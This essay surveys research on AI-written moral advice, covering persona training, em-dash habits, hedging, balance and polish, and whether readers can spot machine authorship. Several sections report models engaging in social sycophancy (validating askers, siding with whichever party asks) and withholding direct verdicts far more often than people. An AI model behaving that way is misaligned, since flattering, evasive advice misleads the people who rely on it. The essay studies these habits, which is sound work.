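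*Open Character Training* (Maiya et al., 2025) describes a public version of a method for training a model's character that companies had mostly kept to themselves. The researchers wrote short lists of first-person statements for 11 personas, including humorous, deeply caring and malevolent ones, and trained three small open models to adopt each. A stronger model was given the statements and answered requests, while the model in training answered without them. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the smaller model to prefer the stronger model's answers to its own. Finally, they had the smaller model write about its own character and talk to a copy of itself, and trained it further on the resulting text.

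To measure the effect of training, researchers offered a model two traits at a time and told it to adopt one while answering a request, without saying which. Another model judged which trait it had chosen. Many such choices produce a ranking of the traits a model favours, and these rankings changed substantially after training. The trained personas also held up better against attempts to make the model drop them than personas created by instructions alone or by adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran. Scores on common tests of ability barely changed.

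The same starting models acquired very different characters, which is good evidence that developers can train a model to use a chosen voice. It is weaker evidence about the moral advice of ChatGPT or Claude, because these models were far smaller than commercial ones and a malevolent persona is much easier to notice than a slightly more even-handed tone.

### The em dash

The em dash shows how quickly a well-known sign of machine writing can appear and disappear. Freeburg proposes that models' habit of using it comes from Markdown, a system of typed symbols for headings, bold text and lists that is common in training text. Markdown often uses hyphens to separate items or sections. Freeburg argues that models learn to mark such boundaries and, in ordinary prose, mark them with em dashes, which are acceptable there. Preference tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit.

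To test this, Freeburg asked 12 models for essays on ten everyday topics, then asked again for flowing prose without Markdown. Eleven models stopped using Markdown completely, and the other used very little. In a further run with four of the models, Freeburg also explicitly banned em dashes. The table shows em dashes per thousand words.

| Instruction | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 | GPT-4.1 |
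|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.75 | 8.46 | 8.66 | 11.51 |
| No Markdown | 0.15 | 0.19 | 4.75 | 8.20 |
| No Markdown or em dashes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.57 | 3.86 |

Freeburg argues that models told to avoid Markdown keep using em dashes because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 fit this explanation, but Claude Opus 4.6 almost stopped using em dashes after an instruction that never mentioned them. Freeburg can attribute this to differences in tuning, but concedes that doing so makes the theory hard to falsify, because tuning can explain either a high count or a low one.

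The evidence from before tuning is also weak. The one base model in the study used far fewer em dashes than the average human essayist, which hardly suggests a strong underlying tendency. Freeburg also mentions Sean Goedecke's rival explanation that models learned to use em dashes from digitised nineteenth-century books, where dashes were common.

Developers may also have taught models by example to use em dashes. Several of the approved replies in OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec contain them, including the one about the break-up. If OpenAI trained its models on such replies, or judged other answers against them, it could have encouraged em dashes without a rule about them.

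Models clearly differ in how often they use em dashes, but the cause is much less clear. In Freeburg's main test, GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per thousand words and GPT-5.4 used 1.43, compared with a human average of 3.23. OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT in May 2025 and retired it there in February 2026, according to the company's release notes. It released GPT-5.4 the following month.

If em dashes occur at random at these average rates, GPT-4.1 would produce a 300-word reply with three em dashes about 3.9 times as often as the average human essayist, so the dashes are modest evidence for GPT-4.1. GPT-5.4 would produce such a reply only about 0.15 times as often as that essayist, so the dashes favour a human over GPT-5.4 by almost seven to one. These ratios also depend on the human writer, since the essays in Freeburg's sample ranged from 0.33 to 17.12 em dashes per thousand words, and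 the highest rate was far above GPT-4.1's. Developers can remove a stylistic mark like this from a model, so it is evidence only about particular versions of the model at a particular time.

### Habits that are hard to remove

Some habits persist in some model versions even when users or developers try to remove them. When explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 still used more of them than the average human essay. When Freeburg asked for 5,000-word essays under the same ban, its rate rose to 6.97 per thousand words, though that figure comes from only three topics. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would now follow custom instructions to avoid em dashes. The later GPT-5.4 did follow Freeburg's ban.

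Hedging also persisted after OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec warned against excessive hedging and disclaimers. The company's release notes show that in March 2026 it was still updating a model to reduce unnecessary caveats. Later that month it cut back on teasing phrases such as "If you want…", and in May it reduced overly long and bullet-heavy answers. OpenAI gave no measurements with these announcements, so it is unclear how far the changes succeeded. Some of these habits may come from the example answers used in training, as with Tülu 3, where later tuning generally left such habits in place.

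Balance on contested questions may last longer than any of these, because OpenAI and Anthropic still want it. But it is only a default, and someone who wants a one-sided reply to post on a forum can ask for one.

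## Hedging, balance and polish as measurable features

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask their models for balanced answers to contested moral questions, but the models may not always give them. Researchers have to count features in both machine and human replies to find out whether hedging, balance or polish points to a machine. Each term covers several habits that don't always occur together.

### Scoring two replies

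Hedging can express doubt about a fact ("your parents may already know") or reluctance to give a verdict ("only you can decide"). A columnist might be unsure what the parents know but quite sure that lying to them is wrong, so the two need separate counts. For balance, a researcher can count the considerations on each side and divide the smaller number by the larger. A score of 1 means both sides got the same number, and 0 means one side got none. Measuring polish requires more features, including mistakes, variation in sentence length, linking phrases, nominalisations and first-person words. First-person words are included because impersonal replies tend to read more smoothly.

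Suppose the woman on the forum gets two replies about her brother's debt. The first, an invention in the default manner of an AI assistant, reads:

> This is a difficult situation, and your hesitation is understandable. Loyalty to your brother matters, and he may need your support right now. At the same time, honesty with your parents matters, and concealment could damage their trust in you both. You might start with a private conversation with your brother, giving him an opportunity to explain his reasons. You could also encourage him to tell your parents himself, perhaps with your assistance. Ultimately, only you can decide what feels right for your family.

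The second, also an invention, is in the manner of a newspaper columnist:

> Don't do it. I know he's your brother, and I know how hard family loyalty can be, because I once kept a secret like this for my sister and spent a year dreading the phone. He's probably ashamed, and he deserves your kindness. But your parents deserve the truth, and hiding it would make you part of the deception. Tell him tonight that you won't lie for him, then offer to sit beside him when he tells them. He may be furious, but he'll get over it.

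| Feature | Assistant's manner | Columnist's manner |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 84 | 86 |
| Doubts about facts ("may need", "probably ashamed") | 2 | 2 |
| Softened or withheld advice ("you might start", "only you can decide") | 4 | 0 |
| Clear verdict on hiding the debt | No | Yes |
| Considerations for and against helping him | 2 and 2 | 2 and 3 |
| Evenness (smaller number divided by larger) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
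| Spelling and grammar mistakes | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation of sentence length, in words | 3.1 | 9.0 |
| Phrases linking a sentence to the one before | 3 | 2 |
| Nouns ending in -tion, -ment, -ness or -ity | 5 | 3 |
| First-person words | 0 | 4 |

The two replies express the same number of factual doubts, contain no mistakes, and discuss the brother as well as the parents. These features are typical of published advice, since newspapers employ editors to remove mistakes and good advisers usually address the case against their advice. A researcher who compared the assistant's reply with hurried forum comments might mistake correct spelling, which only shows care, for a sign of a machine.

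The clearest differences are in the verdict, the sentence lengths and the first-person words. But these may reflect the genre, because a counsellor also leaves decisions to the client and doesn't mention her own sister. The difference in nouns, 5 against 3, is too small to be meaningful in texts this short. Some scores also depend on judgement. The columnist's year of dreading the phone counts here as a reason against keeping the secret, but a stricter scorer might leave it out, which would raise the evenness to 1.

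### Doubt about facts

Early evidence suggested that preference tuning makes models sound more certain about facts. In 2023, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic 284 multiple-choice questions for *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They used 49 differently worded instructions, most of which asked the model to indicate how certain it was. About 20 per cent of the answers contained expressions of certainty ("I'm confident") and 14 per cent expressions of doubt ("I'm not sure"). Only 53 per cent of the answers that expressed certainty were right.

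Zhou and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The base version of GPT-3 and a version trained on example answers both expressed doubt more often than certainty, while the version that had gone through RLHF expressed certainty more often than doubt. This comparison separates the effects of imitation and preference tuning better than most published ones do, though only for one family of models.

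They then looked for the cause in the raters' choices. In several public datasets of ranked answers, expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02 per cent of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47 per cent of those they chose. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, so raters seem to have preferred plain statements. A reward model trained on these datasets favoured plain statements much more strongly than the raters did. Given questions about capital cities, it scored plain openings such as "It's" at 4.03 on average and doubtful ones such as "I think it's" at −1.86. Under the usual formula, that gap of 5.89 points corresponds to a 99.7 per cent chance that a rater would choose the plain version. However, the reward model was given only the openings, without the name of a city, and it might have scored complete answers differently.

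InstructGPT's hedging about the cannonball seems to conflict with these results, but OpenAI had told its contractors to reward such caution. Preference tuning can apparently make a model hedge more or less about facts, depending on what the raters reward.

The models that Zhou and colleagues tested are now old, but newer figures provide no evidence that frequent use of "may" and "perhaps" identifies machine-written text. In Mahapatra's 2026 comparison, models used hedging words at 83 per cent of the human rate. That figure comes from expository essays, so it is weak evidence of how often models express doubt in advice.

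### Reluctance to give a verdict

Models give direct advice much less often than people do. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,027 requests for advice on relationships, identity and other personal matters, along with answers from ordinary people, and put the same requests to 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o judged whether each answer gave clear guidance or only hedged and made vague suggestions. The models avoided direct guidance in 84 per cent of their answers, compared with 21 per cent for people.

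GPT-4o also scored the answers for emotional validation, such as telling the asker that a feeling is understandable. It marked this as present in 72 per cent of the models' answers and 22 per cent of the human ones. Since each answer gets a single yes or no, a longer answer has more chances to get a yes. The gap also depends on who wrote the human answers, because a trained counsellor would probably validate people's feelings more often than volunteers on the internet do.

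More recent models show the same reluctance to very different degrees. In April and May 2026, Klem and Peters tested four of them on 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, 2026). Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 1,000 cases. Klem and Peters submitted each post through both the programming interface for developers (the API) and the public website. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o judged indirect.

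| Model | Developers' interface | Public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 75 | 92 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40 | 46 |

All four models were less direct on the website than through the developers' interface. Companies often add their own instructions and other adjustments to the website version. Klem and Peters suspect that some of these encourage a warmer tone, but their design could not show which adjustment was responsible. Most research uses the developers' interface, so the advice people get may be less direct than that research suggests. The difference also means that training alone doesn't determine how direct a model is.

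The percentages depend on an unreliable measure. Two people who scored 100 of the replies for indirectness agreed on only 74, giving a kappa of 0.36 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). They called 15 of those 74 replies indirect, while GPT-4o called 29 indirect. Cheng and colleagues had reported a kappa of at least 0.70 among three annotators using the same scoring instructions, but those annotators had first discussed their disagreements in a pilot round.

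GPT-4o may misclassify a chatbot's politeness as evasion. These errors would occur mostly on the models' answers, so they would exaggerate the difference between models and people. But GPT-4o would have to misclassify a great many of those answers to account for the whole gap between 84 and 21 per cent.

Preference tuning may therefore reduce doubt about facts while increasing reluctance to judge. This would make sense if raters like a plain answer about a capital city but not a plain statement that someone behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues found that preference datasets reward what they call social sycophancy, which means protecting the asker's self-image. It includes being indirect, validating the asker and accepting their view of the situation. Still, the evidence on factual doubt and on verdicts comes from different models, years and kinds of question. A better test would score both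 kinds of hedging in the same model after each training stage.

### Balance and verdicts

Models readily give verdicts when told to. *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) tested seven older models on 10,826 posts from the same Reddit forum. Each model had to choose one of the forum's five verdicts (the asker is at fault, the other person is, both are, neither is, or more information is needed) and explain it in a paragraph. The models refused to answer less than 0.1 per cent of the time.

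If tuning made all models even-handed, they should have favoured the verdicts that avoid choosing a side. The table shows the percentage of such verdicts from six of the models and from the forum's readers.

| Source of verdict | Asker not at fault | Asker at fault | Both, neither or more information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit's readers | 76 | 17 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 31 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku | 87 | 8 | 5 |
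| PaLM 2 Bison | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1 | 79 | 20 |
| Mistral 7B | 8 | 6 | 86 |
| Gemma 7B | 61 | 15 | 24 |

Only Mistral 7B usually avoided taking sides. Claude Haiku and PaLM 2 took a side slightly more often than Reddit's readers did, and Llama 2 blamed almost everybody who asked. The models differed so much that no single pattern of verdicts could identify a machine, though an extreme pattern might help identify a particular model.

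A reply can also discuss both sides and still firmly favor one. In one post, a woman describes refusing to go into a shop to buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who has social anxiety. Most of the models weighed the sister's need for support against her need to become more independent, but they reached four different verdicts. GPT-4 blamed neither sister and called it "a difficult situation with no clear right or wrong", whereas Claude Haiku praised the refusal as caring. The top Reddit comment hardly weighed anything, and its writer was furious that anyone would use an errand with so much at stake to teach a lesson. The models seem to have missed how much the stakes mattered, and counting the considerations in their replies would not reveal that.

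Cheng and colleagues found that models often give answers that favour whichever party is asking, which is harder to reconcile with even-handedness. They took 1,591 conflicts in which Reddit readers had sided with the asker and had GPT-4o rewrite each story from the other person's point of view. They then asked models whether the asker in each version was in the wrong. In 48 per cent of cases, the answer was no for both versions.

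This test has two weaknesses. Models could answer only that the asker was or was not in the wrong, so a model that thought neither person was to blame would have had to clear both. A story told from the other side may also contain new excuses. But readers had blamed one person in every original story, so it is unlikely that nobody was at fault in nearly half of the conflicts.

Klem and Peters repeated the test with 1,000 pairs and newer models. On the public websites, Gemini cleared both sides 21 per cent of the time, Claude 38 per cent, DeepSeek 43 per cent and ChatGPT 45 per cent. Through the developers' interface, DeepSeek did so 82 per cent of the time and the other three between 11 and 22 per cent. Siding with the asker is clearly common, but the rate depends on the model and on whether people use the website or the developers' interface.

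The woman on the forum could not detect this habit from one reply. If a stranger tells her that her hesitation is understandable, she cannot know whether her brother would have got the same comfort. A reply to her can be right, or at least reasonable, on its own even if the replies to her and her brother, taken together, are not.

Another bias shows up only when researchers vary the question. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually recommended doing nothing, and more often than the participants did. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues confirmed this bias and found that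 all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", however the question was worded.

Suppose the woman asks "Should I tell my parents about the debt?" and gets a "no", then asks "Should I keep the debt from my parents?" and gets another "no". The two answers recommend opposite things. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in more naturalistic cases, where the human participants showed neither.

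Counting words probably makes cautious models look more decisive than they are. "Don't get involved" contains no hedge and gives a definite verdict, so a scorer would group it with the columnist's reply, even though it may come from the same reluctance to disturb anyone as a hedged answer.

### Polish and moral vocabulary

The models that Sachdeva and van Nuenen tested disagreed about verdicts but used similar words to explain them. On a scale from 0 (no distinctive words in common) to 1 (the same mix of distinctive words), explanations from pairs of models scored between 0.25 and 0.40 on average, while models and Redditors scored only 0.13 to 0.15. The models appealed to fairness more often than the Redditors did and talked less about feelings.

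Some of this gap comes from the task. The models had instructions to write an explanatory paragraph, while the Redditors were writing for a forum where users vote comments up or down and enjoy insults.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) describes a more specific habit of moral wording. It sorts 13 models' replies to six dilemmas by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. Human answers most often fall at stage 4, where people justify their judgements by law, duty and social order. At stages 5 and 6, the highest, they appeal to general principles such as rights and justice. The models used the language of these two stages in 86 per cent of their replies, and even the smallest models did so at high rates.

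In the study by Aharoni and colleagues, GPT-4 appealed to the robbery victim's rights. High-minded wording like this may be a better clue to machine authorship than hedging, since it appears even when the verdict is firm. But philosophy graduates write this way too, and the wording doesn't prove that the reasoning is better.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a version of the Chinese model Qwen3-235B used the widest range of moral and reasoning words per reply, and GPT-4o and the Llama models used the narrowest. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* attributes this more to instruction-tuning style than to model size. Length probably explains part of the difference, because the replies with the richest vocabulary also tended to be the most elaborate, and a longer reply has room for more distinct words.

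Polished wording may also affect how good the advice seems. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the higher ratings of GPT-4's answers to their style. That is plausible, because GPT-4's answers differed from the students' in both wording and reasoning, and participants who rated whole answers could not easily separate the two. A researcher could test this by rewriting the students' answers in GPT-4's style without changing their reasons. If the ratings rose to GPT-4's level, style would explain the difference. Raters who mistook polish for moral insight would also reward polish in training.

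### How much the features reveal

Only some aspects of hedging and polish have much support as signs of machine writing. Factual hedging has little support, because the models in the best-known comparisons expressed less doubt than people or than their own base versions. Balance also has little support, because some models take sides more often than people do, and many side with whoever is asking.

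Good evidence links grammatical polish, such as the frequent participial clauses that Reinhart and colleagues counted, to machine writing in long texts. A short reply contains too few of these clauses for a count to be informative. The invented assistant's reply has only one ("giving him an opportunity"), which a person could easily have written.

In short advice, reluctance to give direct guidance is the strongest candidate for a sign of machine writing. At the rates Cheng and colleagues found, a reply that avoids direct guidance is four times as likely to come from a model as from one of their human writers, if both are equally common. But on a forum where machines write 100 of every 1,000 replies, 84 machine replies and 189 human ones would avoid direct guidance. A reader who suspected all 273 would be wrong about 69 per cent of them.

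Checking for emotional validation as well helps, but less than it seems to. It was about 3.3 times as common in the models' answers. If it were independent of indirectness, the two together would be about 13 times as common there, and a reply on the same forum with both features would have a 59 per cent chance of being machine-written. But gentle writers tend to do both, so the features are probably not independent. The real figure is therefore likely to be lower, and it would be lower still on a forum full of counsellors.

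## Whether readers can tell who wrote moral advice

Experiments on whether readers can recognise machine-written moral advice have given conflicting results. Readers did no better than guessing in some experiments, but in others they identified the writer correctly about 71 per cent of the time. The researchers used different models and human writers, and some gave readers far more texts to judge than others.

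### Readers who could only guess

Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023), in *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, studied advice about whether to lie for money. Participants rolled a die in private and earned £0.50 for each point they reported, so reporting a two as a six earned an extra £2. Before reporting, most of them read a short text that urged either honesty or dishonesty. People recruited online wrote half of these texts, and GPT-J, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, wrote the rest.

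GPT-J was a base model that the researchers trained further on the human-written advice, so it had learned by imitation, without preference tuning. They screened the texts from both sources in the same way. Two coders rejected any that were incoherent or gave no clear advice, and grammar-checking software removed those with the most mistakes. This left only 80 texts, 40 from each source.

Some participants knew whether a person or an algorithm had written their advice. The others knew only that the two were equally likely, and they guessed which it was after reporting their die roll. Of 803 guesses, 401 (49.9 per cent) were right. This is good evidence that readers could not recognise GPT-J's imitation of these particular writers. It does not show whether they could recognise the style that preference tuning produces, because GPT-J had not been preference-tuned.

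Dishonest advice could still influence people who didn't know its source. Honest participants would have reported 3.5 on average, and those who read no advice reported 3.98. Participants who read dishonest advice without knowing its source averaged 4.59 when GPT-J had written it and 4.58 when a person had. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect, whoever wrote it. Participants who knew that an algorithm had written their dishonest advice averaged 4.61, so disclosure didn't reduce its influence.

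The result was much the same with a preference-tuned model and more skilled human writers. For *ChatGPT's advice is perceived as better than that of professional advice columnists* (2023), Howe, Fay and colleagues took five questions at random from each of ten advice columns, including Dear Abby, Miss Manners and The Ethicist. They put all 50 to GPT-4 without any instructions about style and removed phrases that revealed the writer, such as "I am a chatbot". About 400 participants each saw one question with the columnist's answer and GPT-4's, and compared the two on several qualities. They learned only afterwards that a computer had written one of the answers, and 54 per cent correctly identified which one.

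GPT-4's answers in this survey averaged 281 words, about twice the length of the columnists'. Howe and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, with about 400 new participants, in which GPT-4 kept to the columnists' length. This time 49 per cent guessed correctly. Neither survey's result differs significantly from 50 per cent. Their statistics imply a margin of error of about seven percentage points for the first survey and five for the second, so readers may have been slightly better than chance at recognising GPT-4, but not much better.

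In both surveys, participants tended to judge GPT-4's answer more balanced, complete, empathetic and helpful than the columnist's. They had just compared the two answers for balance, but this did not help them identify the computer's. Perhaps they did not associate balance with machines, or perhaps some did while others assumed that the better answer must be a person's, and their guesses cancelled out.

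Professional training did not help readers tell who wrote the advice in a smaller study of a Swedish newspaper's advice column. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, asked 43 licensed psychologists and psychotherapists to compare the column's answers with GPT-4's. The questions concerned relationships and mental health, which overlap with moral advice but are not quite the same. The researchers gave the model 20 earlier columns to draw on, told it to imitate a professional psychologist writing for the newspaper, and removed bullet points and other obvious signs of a machine.

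The clinicians identified the writer correctly 45 per cent of the time, although the texts were long (the columnists' answers had a median length of 834 words). They judged only 104 pairs of answers, so the margin of error is about ten points. The researchers had calculated that they needed more than 95 participants for a question of this kind, but ran out of time and money.

Readers may mistake a machine's answer for an expert's because they like it better and assume that the better answer is the expert's. The clinicians generally preferred GPT-4's answers, and about 94 per cent of the time they preferred whichever answer they thought an expert had written. If many of them made this assumption, it could have pushed their accuracy below 50 per cent, though 45 per cent is also well within the range of chance.

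### Readers who did better than chance

The 286 American adults in the study by Aharoni and colleagues were considerably better at telling who wrote the answers once they knew that a computer was involved. Before that, only seven of them (2.5 per cent) suspected that a machine had written any of the answers. More than half thought that undergraduates had written them, which was true of one answer in each pair.

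The participants then looked at the same ten pairs again and tried to pick out the computer's answers. On average, 71 per cent chose correctly, with 82 per cent doing so for a scenario about trying on a shirt in a shop and 58 per cent for one about setting a fire. They did slightly better on breaches of convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, than on moral wrongs, such as robbery.

The participants were less accurate than press coverage suggested. Of the participants, 80.1 per cent were right about more than half of the ten pairs, and someone who guessed on every pair would do that 38 per cent of the time. Dolan (2024), in *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds*, wrongly reported that participants could distinguish the AI's answers "in about 80% of cases".

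When asked how the computer's answers differed, 70 per cent of participants selected word choice, 70 per cent length, 58 per cent emotionality and 37 per cent grammar. GPT-4's answers averaged 405 characters and the students' 324. When participants explained their choices in their own words, 68 per cent remarked at least once on how rational or unemotional the computer's answer was. The list of options did not include hedging or balance. Aharoni and colleagues had also planned to count remarks about multiple perspectives, but dropped that category because it did not fit their coding scheme. Their results therefore can't show whether an even-handed tone helped participants identify GPT-4's answers.

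The researchers had also cut opening phrases such as "In my opinion" from both sources so that people would judge the content. Almost all of GPT-4's answers had begun with such a phrase, so participants would probably have identified GPT-4 more often if the phrases had been left in.

In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) gave 60 scenarios to 30 people, and 30 times to each of two older OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Some scenarios were trivial, such as whether to wait for a promotion before buying a computer. Others were hard dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop a runaway boxcar from hitting five people. Each answer was a yes or no with a written reason.

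New participants, most of them in Britain, then read 45 or 46 answers one at a time. They guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one and earned a small bonus for every correct guess. They were right 64 per cent of the time when text-davinci-002 wrote the machine answers and 71 per cent of the time when text-davinci-003 did. They did better on moral scenarios than on trivial ones with text-davinci-003, but the type of scenario made no significant difference with text-davinci-002.

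Preference tuning may explain why readers detected text-davinci-003 better than text-davinci-002. AI researchers usually describe text-davinci-002 as tuned by imitation and text-davinci-003 as tuned by reinforcement learning. If that is right, the result is consistent with preference tuning making moral answers more recognisable. The difference of seven points is about three and a half standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

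The comparison is still only suggestive, because OpenAI may have changed the training data and much else between the two models, and a different group of participants judged each one. Like OLMo, text-davinci-002 may have learned raters' tastes through imitation.

The answers that Garcia and colleagues excluded also suggest this. Before showing the answers to anyone, they removed those with no clear verdict, such as "it depends" or a reply that argued both sides without choosing. They removed 58 of the 3,600 answers in the text-davinci-002 set and 180 of the 3,600 in the text-davinci-003 set. The same 30 people supplied the human answers in both sets. If the researchers removed the same human answers each time, at least 122 of text-davinci-003's 1,800 answers had no clear verdict, compared with at most 58 of text-davinci-002's.

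The later model therefore seems to have given no verdict more often, although in no more than one answer in ten. Readers never saw those answers. If a missing verdict would have made them suspect a machine, text-davinci-003 was more recognisable than the 71 per cent figure suggests.

Danica Dillion and colleagues also tested how good machine-written moral advice is and whether readers can recognise it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, they first had 501 American adults rate moral explanations written by GPT-3.5-turbo and by other people. They then had 900 participants rate advice that GPT-4o and the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes The Ethicist for The New York Times, had given on 50 dilemmas. Participants rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and about equally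 nuanced. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive words, which may explain part of the difference.

Participants in both studies often identified the AI's text, but The Decoder gives no percentages, so the strength of this result is unclear. The result matters because Howe and colleagues included The Ethicist among their ten columns, and their participants could not reliably tell the columnists' answers from GPT-4's.

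The table shows the experiments for which there are figures. Guessing would give 50 per cent in each of them.

| Experiment | Model | Human writers | Judged by each reader | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leib and colleagues | GPT-J, trained on human advice | Online participants | 1 text | 49.9% |
| Howe and colleagues, first survey | GPT-4 | Advice columnists | 1 pair | 54% |
| Howe and colleagues, matched length | GPT-4 | Advice columnists | 1 pair | 49% |
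| Franke Föyen and colleagues | GPT-4, imitating a columnist | Mental health experts | 2.4 pairs on average | 45% |
| Aharoni and colleagues | GPT-4 | Undergraduates (best answers) | 10 pairs | 71% |
| Garcia and colleagues | text-davinci-002 | Online participants | 46 texts | 64% |
| Garcia and colleagues | text-davinci-003 | Online participants | 45 texts | 71% |
| Garcia and colleagues, reworked answers | text-davinci-002 | Online participants | 46 texts | Under 60% |

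### Why the results differ

The percentages are not all on the same scale, because it is easier to pick the machine's text out of a pair than to judge one text alone. A standard model from psychology shows by how much. Suppose each text gives the reader an impression of how machine-like it is, and these impressions form two bell curves of equal width, one for machine texts and one for human texts. If the centres of the curves are d standard deviations apart, and readers see equal numbers of both kinds, then

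chance of being right about a pair = Φ(d / √2)

best chance of being right about a single text = Φ(d / 2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A reader who is right about 71 per cent of pairs has a d of about 0.78, and would be right about only 65 per cent of single texts. In the other direction, the 64 and 71 per cent that Garcia and colleagues found for single texts correspond to about 69 and 78 per cent for pairs. On this reckoning, their participants recognised text-davinci-003 more easily than the participants of Aharoni and colleagues recognised GPT-4. The figure for pairs is also a rough AUROC for human readers, about 0.7 to 0.8 in these two studies.

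The choice of human writers probably explains much of the remaining disagreement. Garcia and colleagues used unselected answers from people recruited online, who wrote briefly and made typing mistakes. Aharoni and colleagues chose the best student answers and corrected some of the grammar, so their human answers were better, but still the work of beginners. Professional columnists write polished prose, as GPT-4 does, and readers who compared the two mostly had to guess which was which.

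This explanation does not fit every result. Appiah's writing is as polished as any columnist's, yet readers often recognised GPT-4o's advice when they compared it with his. They could not recognise GPT-J's writing even when the texts beside it were by ordinary people. The researchers had trained GPT-J on those people's writing and screened out the clumsiest texts by both the model and the people.

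Instructions to imitate a person also matter. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) suggest that readers recognised GPT-4 in the study by Aharoni and colleagues because nobody had told it to write like a human expert. They tested usefulness and preference, but not whether readers could tell who wrote the advice. Their explanation can't be complete, because Howe and colleagues didn't give GPT-4 that instruction either, and their readers did not recognise it.

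The reworked answers in the table are better evidence. Garcia and colleagues had an OpenAI model rewrite text-davinci-002's answers, with three human examples to imitate. They told it to use simple language, keep each answer under 120 characters and make an occasional spelling mistake. The scenarios and arguments stayed the same, but readers' accuracy fell from 64 per cent to below 60 per cent. Accuracy was still better than chance, so length and spelling mistakes were not the only clues.

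Readers may also need to see several texts before they can recognise a model's writing. In the experiments where they did no better than chance, each reader judged a single text or, on average, no more than two or three pairs. Aharoni and colleagues showed every participant ten pairs, twice. Someone who has read ten pairs can notice that one answer in each is structured the same way, even if neither answer in the first pair seemed odd. The researchers suggest that participants may have spotted such similarities in retrospect.

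Most of the readers who saw the fewest texts also had to tell a model from professionals, so the results can't separate the two explanations. A researcher could separate them by showing one group a single pair of answers from a columnist and a model, and another group 20 pairs from the same two sources. If repetition helps, the second group should improve as it goes along. The woman on the forum would have to look up the stranger's other replies to get the same advantage.

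She also has no warning, unlike everyone whose guesses are in the table. The share who suspected a machine unprompted, 2.5 per cent, is a better guide to her position, although some participants may have had a suspicion and not typed it in. Chatbots have become much more familiar since that survey, so a similar group might well be more suspicious today.

### Which clues readers trust

Readers often rely on the wrong clues. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether personal profiles were written by a person or an AI. Some profiles came from real Airbnb hosts, freelancers and dating-site users, and the rest from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 trained on such profiles. In the three main experiments, participants were right only 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Paying them for accuracy did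 not help, and neither did telling them after each guess whether they were right.

Participants still agreed with one another more often than chance would produce, so their guesses were not random. They took first-person words and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither reliably distinguished people's profiles from the models'. They also took grammatical mistakes as a slight sign of a machine, although mistakes were more common in the human profiles. Repetition and nonsense were better signs of a machine. A rule that flagged any profile that at least one rater in three had found repetitive or nonsensical was right 58.8 per cent of the time, more often than the people who had tried to identify the machine directly.

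These habits make readers easy to fool. Jakesch and colleagues used participants' earlier judgements to select machine-written profiles that people were likely to find human. New participants judged the selected profiles to be human 66 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for profiles written by people.

A clue that is useless for one model can work for another. The models that wrote profiles had learned from thousands of people describing themselves, so "I" and "my" didn't help readers tell their profiles from human ones. Garcia and colleagues' participants also associated the first person with human writers, but they were right, because people in that experiment used it much more than OpenAI's models did. Short answers and typing mistakes were good signs of a human writer too, until the researchers reworked the machine's answers. The reworked answers contained about as many typing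 mistakes as the human ones, but readers still treated mistakes as a human trait to some extent.

One of the best clues was that the models repeated the question's wording. The scenarios asked whether it was "appropriate" to do something, and the models tended to begin by repeating the phrase, as in "it is not appropriate to leave this man by the side of the road". Participants noticed the word and often attributed answers that contained it to an AI. GPT-4's habit of opening with "In my opinion" may have had a similar cause, since Aharoni and colleagues had asked whether each act was wrong "in your opinion". Such repetition depends on the question's wording and may not appear in a reply to a rambling forum post.

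In the reworked answers, participants also treated words about gains and losses, such as "save" and "sacrificing", as signs of an AI, and these words were more common in the machine's answers. But the models' answers favored sacrificing one person to save several no more than people's answers did, and text-davinci-003's favored it less in the most personal dilemmas. A reader who expects a machine to decide by cold calculation may therefore identify the writer correctly but be wrong about what the machine would recommend.

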